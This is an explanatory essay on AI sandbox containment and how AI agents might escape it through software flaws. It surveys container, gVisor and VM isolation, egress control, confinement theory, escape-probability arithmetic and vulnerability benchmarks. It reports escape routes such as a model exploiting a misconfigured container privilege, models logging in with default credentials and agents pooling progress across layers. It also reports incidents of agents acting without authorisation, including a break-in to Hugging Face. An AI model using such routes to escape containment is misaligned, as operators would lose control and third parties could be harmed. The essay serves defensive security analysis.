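# Machine discovery of software vulnerabilities as a route for AI systems to escape containment

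## How AI systems are contained, and where software flaws come in

Companies and public institutes that test advanced AI systems usually run them inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program's actions away from other systems. Sandboxes are software, and software of any size contains mistakes. People have searched for such mistakes for decades, by hand and with automatic tools, and AI systems now do so too. A model could conceivably find a mistake in the software around it and use it to escape. How likely that is depends a good deal on how sandboxes work and on what other barriers separate them from the open internet.

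### Why an AI agent gets a command line

A language model on its own only produces text. It needs tools to do work, and a model that works with tools in a loop is called an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the model, external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows among an agent's parts. The most important tool here is the command line, which takes typed instructions to a computer and returns the results. With it, an agent can do much of what a programmer does at a keyboard.

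The most obvious reason to give an AI agent a command line is programming. To fix a bug, an agent has to install the program's libraries, run the program, read the failed tests and try again. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, describe this as a move from writing code to interacting with an environment. Security tests need a command line even more, because an agent can't attack a practice target without sending it data.

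The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. *Sandboxing*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how this works in Inspect, AISI's framework for testing models. The main test process runs outside the sandbox and handles each request from the model, and only the resulting work, such as a shell command, goes inside. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, are stored on the servers that compute its answers. An escape therefore need not involve the weights. It means only that the agent has gained access beyond the boundary meant to contain it.

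An ordinary intruder must first get code to run on the target machine, which is often the hard part, whereas an agent can already run code in its sandbox. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, note that operators grant this ability by design, so the only open question is whether the agent can get out. NVIDIA makes the same point about coding tools in its advice to developers.

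### The layers, from the inside out

AISI sorts the restrictions on an agent along separate axes: tooling (what the agent may use, and whether it may run code), host (what stops it from taking over the machine it runs on) and network (what it can reach from that machine). Once an agent has a command line, tooling restrictions do little because a shell can run almost anything, so containment depends mainly on the host and network restrictions.

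On the host, the lightest option is a container. To open a file, start another program or send data, any program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs in a container use the same kernel as everything else on the machine, but rules inside the kernel hide some files and processes from them and refuse some of their calls. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) describes this as direct access to some of the kernel's functions and denial of the rest.

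The kernel enforces a container's rules, but the sandboxed code also talks to it directly, and it is enormous. gVisor's developers describe such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". They have a competing design to promote, but MITRE's *MID 015*, an entry in a public catalogue of defences, also ranks containers as weaker isolation than virtual machines, because kernels typically have a larger attack surface (the sum of the ways in which a hostile program can interact with the rest of a system) than the software behind virtual machines. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can gain access to everything the kernel controls. On a personal computer, that includes the user's other files, the browser history and the network, as gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) points out. On a shared server, it would include the other containers.

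An administrator can reduce the kernel's exposure by permitting only the system calls that one known program needs, but other programs may then fail to run. A list loose enough for most programs leaves most of the kernel exposed. A tight list is particularly hard to use with an agent that has to install and run whatever its task demands.

A userspace kernel sits between sandboxed code and the host's kernel. gVisor's main component, the Sentry, acts as the kernel for the sandboxed code but runs on the host as an ordinary program with very few privileges. It intercepts the code's system calls and handles them using its own reimplementation of Linux. For example, if a program requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in a private table without involving the host. When a request does need the host, the Sentry makes its own system calls from a restricted list.

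So a flaw in the Sentry would give an agent control of a process that can do little. To go further, the agent would need a second flaw, in the host's kernel, that the Sentry's few permitted calls can trigger. Using flaws together like this is called chaining exploits. The Sentry and the Linux kernel share no code, so a single mistake is unlikely to compromise both, and the Sentry is written in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. This is the developers' own account of gVisor. They also say that it does little against side channels, which leak data through the shared processor, and nothing about a flaw in the container manager that would start the workload without gVisor.

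A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel, and a hypervisor on the host uses processor features to isolate it. An agent that takes over the kernel inside controls only the simulated computer. To escape, the agent needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the code that imitates disks, network cards and other devices. Such a flaw could give it broad privileges on the host.

Virtual machines used to have too much overhead for many short jobs. *Firecracker* (2020), by engineers at Amazon Web Services, describes the traditional choice as one between strong security with high overhead and weaker security with little overhead. To avoid this tradeoff, the engineers built a stripped-down "microVM" for small cloud workloads, which they reported was handling trillions of requests a month. According to a passage quoted in a summary of *Firecracker*, security improves because the critical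 boundary rests on hardware and "comparatively simpler software" instead of the operating system.

gVisor's *Security Model* cautions that the code that emulates devices for a virtual machine can be more complex than a plain system call, that its supporting programs often run without a sandbox of their own, and that hypervisors have also had serious flaws. One flaw it cites, in the Xen hypervisor, required only that the attacker could run code, which an agent can do from the start. These sources suggest that a virtual machine is generally the stronger barrier, but how much stronger depends on how many emulated devices the operator has attached to it.

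The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, takes the same view. According to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its 2022 and 2024 guidance, the separation that a kernel enforces between ordinary containers is generally not a strong security boundary on its own. Operators should treat a hypervisor as the bare minimum and put containers inside it to remove network access and other privileges that the workload does not need. The threat from human attackers was enough to prompt this advice, which was not about rogue AI. LexisNexis (2024) recorded the container guidance in February 2024 as help for businesses that run applications in the cloud.

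According to Marchand and colleagues, the largest cloud providers typically use microVMs or userspace kernels, while much of the open-source agent software and the tooling on developers' own machines still relies on standard Docker containers because they are fast and widely compatible.

### The network outside the box

The barriers described so far protect the host. Egress control limits what the sandbox can reach over the network. A firewall or a proxy enforces this limit; a proxy is a relay that inspects each request and forwards only approved ones. An agent that exploits a flaw in either one gains access to some or all of the internet without attacking the container or the kernel.

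In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took actions nobody had sanctioned, the NCSC published interim advice, which Turner summarizes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC says operators should deny network access by default and list the permitted connections. Where a list is not precise enough, a proxy can hold unusual requests until a person approves them. The agency grades network restriction on four levels, from unrestricted access to no external network with the model hosted locally. It grades the isolation of the computer in the same way, up to dedicated hardware. For particularly risky work, it prefers a disconnected environment, with the tools and information downloaded beforehand.

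That last arrangement is safe but inconvenient. An agent gets more done if it can fetch a missing library when it needs one, so operators tend to allow some network access, and every service the agent can reach becomes part of the attack surface. gVisor's developers warn that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if the host offers a vulnerable service over the network. The proxy that enforces the access rules is also a reachable service that may have exploitable flaws.

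The organisation's internal network is the next layer beyond the host and its firewall. In an AI laboratory, it would connect the machines that run other tests, the servers that hold the model weights, and the code repositories. Segmentation (internal firewalls between zones) and identity checks keep these apart. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how poor segmentation lets an intruder who has compromised one agent's environment move into the next, and how one theft opens several systems when agents share long-lived secret keys. They wrote for organisations in general, and their scenarios involve procurement and customer support, but the same mechanism applies to a laboratory. Judging how well laboratories guard against it would require evidence about laboratories themselves.

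The NCSC counts every key, token and logged-in session within an agent's reach as part of the "blast radius", the damage that a misbehaving agent could do. One remedy it suggests is to have a proxy add the credential to each request so that the agent never sees it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds a recommendation to run the agent's commands, the supporting infrastructure and the model itself on separate systems, so that an agent that breaks out of its sandbox is not on the same system as its own weights.

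### Flaws, exploits and passwords

A vulnerability is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system was meant to prevent. An exploit is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability to do this. Vulnerabilities far outnumber exploits because many flaws only crash a program or require rare conditions.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no patch exists. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability in a system whose owner has not yet installed the fix. A zero-day becomes an n-day when it is disclosed, and it remains one for years if the system's operator never updates.

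Some of the best-known flaws are coding errors. Dirty COW, which became public in 2016, was a timing error in the Linux kernel. A program that ran several operations at once could make the kernel write to memory it should have protected. Every system running an affected kernel had the flaw, however carefully its operators had set up their containers.

In a misconfiguration, the code works as written but the operator has set it up badly. A typical case is a container with access to the container manager's control channel, which lets any program in the container start a new one with full rights over the host. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that such mistakes arise easily in developers' tools, improvised test set-ups and fast-changing prototypes. Somebody has to notice the setting and correct it, because there is no faulty code to patch.

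Logging in with a leaked or default password requires no malfunction, since the system admits anyone who presents the right credentials. While building SandboxEscapeBench, a set of staged escapes, Marchand and colleagues found that some models ignored the planted flaw and logged in to the host with the virtual-machine software's default credentials, which anyone can look up.

Reports of AI escapes often fail to distinguish configuration mistakes from coding flaws, though exploiting them can take very different abilities. Trying a factory password takes persistence and general knowledge. Finding a zero-day in a hypervisor takes a skill that few human experts have, and careful configuration and patching don't protect against it, which leaves only the next layer of containment. Escapes through configuration mistakes are evidence of how well operators set up their sandboxes. Only coding flaws,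 especially unknown ones, bear on whether AI systems will outgrow sandboxes that competent people have configured well.

### How an agent looks for a flaw

An agent searches for vulnerabilities in a loop. It reads the source code, if it has any, or sends requests to a running service and studies the replies. It then guesses at a flaw, such as a function that uses a caller-supplied length without checking it, or a service that checks identity on one path but not on another. It writes a test that should misbehave if the guess is right, runs it, and looks for a crash, exposed data that should have stayed hidden, or access that should have been refused. Usually nothing happens, and the agent revises its guess. When something does happen, it repeats the test and rules out innocent explanations.

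Fuzzing, the standard automatic method, runs part of this loop without reading the code and with little guessing. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and waits for a crash. gVisor's developers continuously run one against the Sentry. A language model can also read code and choose its next test for a reason. This is a problem for sandboxes because Linux, gVisor and Firecracker are all open source, so a model could study the code used to contain it.

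Marchand and colleagues printed part of one successful run by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, which took 47 tool calls. The model first checked which user it was running as and what rights it had. It looked for an exposed control channel but found none, then tried to access the host's disk directly and was denied. Next it decoded the container's list of special privileges and recognised one that the operator should never have granted, because it permits reading files on the host. Its first program to use that privilege failed, so it worked out why from the error messages, changed the program, and read the file. The run shows the model working through failed attempts, but it isn't evidence of original discovery, because the flaw was a misconfiguration and the technique was years old.

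Weaker models skip the confirmation step. In the same tests, DeepSeek-R1 reported success in most of its failed attempts, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 never did. False alarms do little to hinder an agent in a sandbox, but they matter a great deal to anyone counting the flaws a model reports.

### From a flaw to an escape

To escape containment, an agent has to find a software flaw, exploit it, cross the boundary, reach the internet, and then act or persist outside. Each of these steps can fail independently.

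Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different skills. To test exploitation separately, Marchand and colleagues told the models in some runs which vulnerability was present, and the models still sometimes failed the harder tasks. In their longer runs, agents sometimes crashed their own sandbox while attempting an exploit and could not issue any more commands.

A working exploit may not cross any containment boundary. Privilege escalation, the move from limited rights to greater ones, can make an agent administrator of a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer) while leaving it confined there. An agent that does cross a boundary may only reach another layer of containment. The researchers had put each container inside a virtual machine, so a model that broke out of its container was still inside the virtual machine, as they intended.

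An AI system can also reach the internet without escaping its sandbox. AISI has described a cyber test in which agents acted without authorisation on the live internet and accessed the developer platform GitHub. AISI said that no sandbox had failed and that its testers had deliberately allowed internet access, which was common practice at the time.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 50% chance of clearing each of the five stages, given that it has cleared the ones before. It clears all five in about 3% of attempts, but over a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%. Real attempts are not independent. If the sandbox has no flaw within the agent's reach, every attempt will fail, and a conspicuous failure may alert staff. But laboratories run agents in very large numbers, so a low success rate per attempt is not by itself reassuring.

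An agent that escaped containment would still need access to its model. The NCSC advises operators to keep the means to halt an agent immediately. Turner reports the NCSC's view that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, and that operators should also be able to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the servers that run the model. Without that connection, an escaped agent cannot choose its next step unless it has copied the model's weights or found another model to call. Any program it had already started on someone else's machine would keep running.

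## Theoretical arguments about flaws and confinement

Computer scientists asked whether one program can safely confine another long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem. He wanted a solution that covers any program, including one written to leak data, even if the program stops working when confined.

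### From leaking data to escaping

Lampson listed ways a program could leak data and sorted them into three kinds. Storage channels are places the program can write to and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program's owner is supposed to receive, such as a copy of the bill. The program could encode a few bits of data in the amount billed. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from the slowdowns.

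The simplest way to confine a program is total isolation, in which it calls no other program. This is impractical because even opening a file requires a call to the operating system. Lampson therefore proposed a weaker rule, which he named transitivity. Any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. Nobody can confine the operating system, so its developers have to make it trustworthy by finding and blocking every channel. Lampson thought this feasible but conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel "in any system of even moderate complexity".

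Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 reply by Lipner, who thought that closing the covert channels would carry an "unreasonable performance penalty". Lampson had already suggested a less demanding approach: accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

To escape, an AI agent has to gain access to systems outside its sandbox, which is more than leaking information. Covert channels therefore matter less than transitivity, because they usually carry very little data and need a receiver outside who is already listening. Transitivity means that the operator must either trust or confine every service attached to the sandbox, such as a proxy or a software package repository.

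In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy treated the question as one of security engineering. They searched a public vulnerability database for common sandboxing and virtual-machine products. Every major product they checked had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years, and new ones were being found fast enough to suggest that many remained. They thought people could probably fix all the flaws that are easy for a human to find, but saw no reason to expect these products ever to withstand an intelligence greater than ours. Unlike the database findings, this prediction was conjecture, because no such system existed to test in 2017. They left bounds on an AI's ability to find particular types of flaw to future work.

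Babcock and colleagues also graded containment by the burden it places on researchers. "Light" containment includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, which are commonly used to contain AI agents today. "Medium" containment adds modest costs, for example for specialised hardware. "Heavy" containment would restrict a system to something like a few yes-or-no answers. They expected light measures to fail against a superintelligence and competition to deter laboratories from using heavy ones. They regarded containment as a temporary tool for testing systems whose safety would eventually have to come from other measures. They noted that even physically disconnecting an AI system from the internet does not stop it from tampering with its test results, the monitoring software or the hardware.

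### The undecidability argument

Some researchers make the stronger claim that containment is impossible in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) derives this from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

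The argument runs as follows. Suppose that a perfect test, Harm(R, D), could say whether running program R on input D would harm people. Now write a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T with an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then does something harmful. It reaches the harmful step only if T stops. So:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T stops on input I.

Anyone with a test that always correctly predicts whether a program will cause harm could use it to solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible, so no such test can exist. Because Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a strategy that blocks a program when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise, they conclude that containment is impossible too. They add that, by Rice's theorem, no test can always tell whether a program has a given property that some programs have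 and others lack, such as being intelligent.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues looks sound, but it covers less than their paper's title suggests. Roman Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about containment, observes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that it works "only for arbitrary programs". It rules out a single method that is correct for all programs, but does not rule out proofs about a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues know this, and they mention formal verification, the branch of computer science that produces such proofs. They reply that its techniques work only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

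That reply is about the program inside the sandbox, but an engineer can instead prove something about the sandbox itself. One example is the claim that no program running in the sandbox can write to memory outside its allotted area. This claim covers every program that could run there, however capable, but it is a statement about one fixed piece of software, so nobody has to predict what the program inside will do.

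A sandbox can also block some harmless actions to be safe, which the definition used by Alfonseca and colleagues does not allow. For example, an operator can block all network traffic, even though much of it is harmless, and no theorem rules this out. Undecidability is a problem only if the operator insists on permitting every harmless action while blocking every harmful one.

### What a verified kernel guarantees

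Proofs of this kind exist for real kernels. The best known is for seL4, a microkernel (a very small kernel that leaves jobs such as running device drivers to separate programs). Its developers wrote a formal description of what the kernel should do and used proof-checking software to show that the code does it. The C code is 8,830 lines long, according to slides by NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where the developers worked. The proofs establish, among other things, that no program can read or write anything without authority. According to the developers, the proofs also rule out buffer overflows (writes past the end of a block of memory) and several other common programming errors. An agent could study the code indefinitely without finding such a flaw, provided that the proofs' assumptions hold.

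seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those assumptions. The hardware has to work as the formal model describes. About 340 lines of assembly code, on one family of processors, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be right without proof. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, which belong to Lampson's covert kind. The developers say that such a list is an advantage, since it reduces what people must check by other means from many thousands of lines to a few small pieces.

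Devices are a bigger gap in the proofs for AI work. Many network and graphics cards can write directly to a computer's memory without going through the processor. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or do not misbehave. NICTA's proof that information does not flow between separated programs required the operator to disable direct memory access. Babcock and colleagues singled out graphics drivers as a danger because these drivers combine a complicated attack surface with low-level access to hardware. An agent that trains models on a graphics card would be using a component that needs its own proof.

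The security proofs also depend on correct configuration, according to a file of caveats published with seL4. If an operator grants a program too much authority, the kernel will enforce those permissions as written. Programs that provide services to the agent raise a similar problem. An agent that needs ordinary Linux tools would probably run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, with other programs supplying the disk and network. If the network program has permission to use the internet and the agent exploits a flaw to take over that program, the agent gains internet access without breaking any of the kernel's guarantees.

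So a kernel without exploitable coding flaws is possible, at least at this size. A complete sandbox with Linux, a network connection and a graphics card is far larger, and an operator who can't prove it secure has to treat its security as a matter of probability.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt ends in an escape. If N attempts are independent, the chance of at least one escape is

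1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,200, the probability of escape is about 70%. It reaches 50% at 693 attempts. An N of 1,200 is plausible, since roughly that many OpenAI agents were running in the July 2026 evaluation from which some of them broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Testing can't easily show that p is small enough. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, p could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, the usual 95% upper limit. At that rate, another 1,200 attempts would give about a 97% chance of an escape.

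A second layer greatly reduces the chance of escape if it is independent of the first. An agent that must break both in one attempt succeeds with probability p², or one in a million, so 1,200 attempts give it a total chance of about 0.12%. It would need about 1.2 million attempts to get back to 70%.

Layers that share a kernel or a credential are not independent. Two containers on one machine share a kernel, so a single kernel flaw may defeat both. If one in ten successful attacks on the first layer also opens the second, the chance of escape per attempt is 0.0001, instead of 0.000001 for independent layers, and the chance over 1,200 attempts is about 11%. A shared credential can be worse, since a key left inside the first layer may open the second every time. Babcock and colleagues recommended combining dissimilar mechanisms for this reason, and gVisor's separate reimplementation of Linux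 is one such mechanism.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt starts from nothing. Suppose instead that agents can leave each other notes, or that a breach stays open after the agent that made it has stopped. The agents then work on the first layer until one of them gets through, and every later attempt goes straight to the second. They need only two successes among the 1,200 attempts, and the chance of that is

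1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N−1),

or about 34%. The layers are exactly as strong as they were when the answer was 0.12%. What changed is that the agents kept their progress. Babcock and colleagues wanted intrusion detection between layers partly to prevent this, and resetting sandboxes and keeping agents from communicating would serve the same purpose.

Dependence between attempts can also help the operator. If p = 0.001 because one sandbox in a thousand has a flaw that the model always finds, then 1,200 attempts on identical sandboxes have a total chance of success of 0.1%, the same as a single attempt. Copies of one model probably fall between this case and full independence, since they have the same abilities but don't always make the same guesses. Where they fall depends on how many flaws the model can find.

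### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Security researchers have argued for over twenty years about how many flaws software contains, mainly to decide whether looking for them is worth the effort. Fixing one vulnerability removes a tenth of an intruder's options if a program has ten, but makes no noticeable difference if it has ten thousand. Schneier, in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014), applied this to whether American intelligence agencies should keep zero-days for their own use or report them. He mentions the security analyst Dan Geer's proposal that the US government corner the market in vulnerabilities and fix them all, which could work only if the supply is limited.

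Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) was an early attempt to measure this. A release of a program has a fixed set of flaws, so if people are depleting them, they should find fewer as the release ages. Rescorla looked for such a decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, but found no clear evidence of one. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. The data were noisy, and he claimed only that he could not exclude a constant rate of discovery. He also cited Ross Anderson's argument that having many hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker, who needs to find only one of them, while the defender needs to find them all.

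Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), had better data on one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers have long put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them, and found that 87 were already in the first release they studied, from 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and Ozment and Schechter used a statistical model to estimate that 67.6% of them had been found. This is evidence of depletion, but it was slow, since half of the old flaws reported took at least 2.6 years to find.

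Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities, so some of the decline may reflect fading interest. Still, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both became less vulnerable with age.

The 67.6% can cover only the kinds of flaws that people were finding at the time. In April 2026 VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's networking code, so the flaw was present for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) that this happens whenever search tools improve sharply, and recalls it happening when fuzzers became much more effective. People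 assume that the rate of discovery will stay about the same, and then learn from a new tool's results that their estimates were far too low. On this view, a program in which one searcher finds almost no flaws may still contain many that a searcher with better tools could find.

If two searchers rarely find the same flaw, a defender's patches will mostly miss the flaws that an attacker has found. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND studied a private collection of zero-day exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). According to The Intercept (2017), they found that the exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws became public or the exploits stopped working. About a quarter lasted a decade or longer, another quarter lasted less than eighteen months, and severe flaws did not disappear any sooner than minor ones. In slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions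 Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Ablon gives the rate of independent rediscovery as 5.7% a year and cautions that the result depends heavily on the time interval chosen.

Those numbers support the dense view, but they come from one collection, which Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls small and potentially idiosyncratic. The article adds that the rate at which flaws become public is an imperfect guide to how often rival agencies find them in secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit vendor Exodus, put the average life closer to one year, with a maximum of three.

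Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful but still favoured fixing them, because some are much easier to find than others and searchers tend to converge on those. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. Rescorla's analysis had assumed that every remaining flaw was equally likely to be the next one found. Thor Lancelot Simon objected to this assumption on a mailing list in 2004, arguing that people experienced in a field tend to think alike. Rescorla did not accept that the objection followed from this. Simon's point seems much stronger for copies of one AI model, which share the same training.

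A blog post by Errata Security (2016) offers a compromise. It argues that vulnerabilities are sparse enough for researchers to exhaust the flaws in one program they study intensively, but that the world's software as a whole is enormous and gains new flaws faster than anyone can remove them. A recent case fits the claim about intensively studied programs. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by the maintainer of the data-transfer program curl, reports that an AI scan of that heavily studied code listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The project's security team accepted one of them, of low severity.

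### What each answer means for a model in a sandbox

If flaws are sparse, a laboratory can protect itself by first running its strongest model against its own sandbox and fixing what the model finds, until it finds nothing more. Later copies of that model would then face a sandbox with no flaws left that they could find. Simon's argument that similar minds find similar flaws supports this plan. The low rediscovery rate in the RAND data would be only weak evidence against it, because those data came from people. The laboratory would have to repeat the search for every more capable model, ideally before giving that model any chance to escape, and after every change to the sandbox. Shostack + Friends Blog points out that any change to code, including a fix, may introduce a new problem.

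If flaws are dense, the laboratory and the agent will mostly find different ones. Patching then hardly lowers p, separate attempts come closer to being independent, and the 70% figure becomes a better guide than the 0.1% one. The operator would do better to remove services from the sandbox, add dissimilar layers and stop agents from building on each other's progress. Gaynor recommends removing whole classes of flaw, as memory-safe programming languages do with buffer overflows, and this works even against flaws that nobody has found. He describes an old program with thousands of database and web-page flaws. A team fixed thousands of them in a week or two by replacing the unsafe way of writing database queries and then forbidding it.

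Errata Security's compromise is probably the best description of a real sandbox. A small hypervisor that many experts have studied may have few flaws left. The proxies, package stores and test programs around it get less attention and change more often, so an agent looking for a way out would be more likely to find one there.

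## Tests with planted or known flaws: capture-the-flag exercises, benchmarks and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A model's ability to find ways out of a sandbox depends partly on how good it is at finding software flaws. The simplest way to measure this skill is to give the model software with a flaw the testers already know about. They may have planted the flaw, or they may use an old version of a real program from before its developers fixed the flaw. Because the flaw is known, a computer can mark thousands of attempts, and testers can give different models the same tasks.

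Testers who have a list of a program's flaws can also count how many a model misses. If they plant forty flaws and the model finds seven, they know it missed thirty-three. They can't get this count for a program that people are using today, because nobody knows how many flaws it has.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, a player exploits a planted flaw to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. Universities, security companies and government bodies run CTF contests for people, and researchers reuse the tasks to test AI agents. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four professional-level contests held from 2022 to 2024. The tasks cover web security, cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form) and several other fields. An agent gets a short description, some files and a command line,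 and scores only if it retrieves the right flag.

One of the simpler tasks is a website that asks for a password and several one-time codes. The agent gets a copy of the site's source code, in which the programmer has left a working username and password. The function that checks the one-time codes also has a type-checking bug, so it accepts an input that isn't a code. An agent that notices both mistakes can log in to the real server and read the flag.

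The hardest task is a cryptography problem called Robust CBC. The solution combines several insights about how the scheme treats shortened messages, and the fastest human team took 24 hours and 54 minutes to find it. Zhang and colleagues gave the models a version broken into steps that named the type of attack to use, but none of the models could carry out the attack.

Cybench measures the difficulty of each task by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranges from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. These times predicted the models' results well. Later researchers also used human solving times to build a measure of progress, the cyber time horizon.

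In 2024, Claude 3 Opus solved 10% of the tasks, GPT-4o 12.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 17.5%, with one attempt each. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. These scores partly reflect the test set-up, which gave each agent only 15 turns and kept only the last three in its memory. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a fuller terminal, three attempts and guiding questions, it found the flag in 27.5% of tasks, including one that had taken people just over two hours. The model seems to have had knowledge of the harder attacks that it could not put together on its own.

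Cybench scores rose quickly after that. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI test results, lists Claude Opus 4 at 38% in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% that September. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the test results published with the model), Anthropic reported that the model had solved every task it tried in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer a sufficient measure of its best models.

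These numbers are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, used its own agent set-up, and corrected a marking error that had counted some right answers as wrong. Even if Mythos Preview had failed all five missing tasks, it would have scored 87.5%, five times the best result of 2024. Better tooling is very unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Models are close to solving every task in other CTF sets too. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's professional-level set, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, with a task counted as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded. That scoring is generous for judging a tool's reliability but fair for judging escape risk, because one success is enough for an escape. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 20 of 22 set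 challenges at least once in Irregular's tests.

AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work there, cite its finding that models solved under 10% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and roughly 50% in 2025. 2025 was also the first year a model completed an expert-level task, which calls for more than ten years of experience. A single success is evidence that a model can sometimes complete such a task, but little evidence of how often. The apprentice figure is probably the better guide to ordinary performance at the time.

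Live contests allow a more direct comparison with people, because everyone sees the tasks for the first time on the same day. Machines began competing in them before language models were useful for this work. In 2016 a program called Mayhem won an all-machine tournament held by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and became the first machine invited to the capture-the-flag tournament at the hacker conference DEF CON (DARPA, 2016). Marchand and colleagues write that the best recent models now beat the median human score in the qualifying rounds of contests.

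That comparison can mislead if the model is working through old tasks instead of competing on the day, because people publish their solutions after a contest and the model may have read them in training. Zhang and colleagues describe a case from another CTF collection, whose developers found that Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals of a student contest but scored nothing on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. Beating the median entrant also doesn't show that a model can match the best human teams, or that it could break out of a well-kept sandbox, which few people could do.

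### Known flaws in real programs

People write CTF tasks to be solved, so the tasks tend to be small and contain little except the puzzle. Researchers have therefore turned to accidental flaws in real software. CVE-Bench, one of the smaller collections, has 40 of these flaws from 26 projects and tests whether agents can exploit web applications. (CVE is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, each with its own number.) Marchand and colleagues cite a success rate of 10% when the test treats the flaw as unknown and 13% when the test treats it as public. The extra information made little difference, which suggests that in 2025 agents struggled more with exploiting these flaws than with locating them.

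*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in June 2025, is a much larger collection of 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. They come from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on important open-source programs. A typical project has about 390,000 lines of code. One of the projects is QEMU, which can serve as the hypervisor of a virtual machine, so the set includes at least some of the software used to contain AI agents.

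In the main task, the agent gets the source code from before the fix and a description of the flaw (median length 24 words), and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. Wang and colleagues compile each program with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. They run the agent's input on the versions from just before and just after the fix. The agent succeeds if the old version crashes and the new one doesn't, since the crash must then come from the flaw that the developers fixed.

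Triggering a software flaw is hard for people and for older tools. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report, and another in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to expose flaws in OSS-Fuzz projects. In one successful run, GPT-4.1 searched the source code of an image program for the function named in the vulnerability's description, found a sample file of the right format, and built a damaged copy of it. The program crashed only after the agent added a single byte to the damaged copy.

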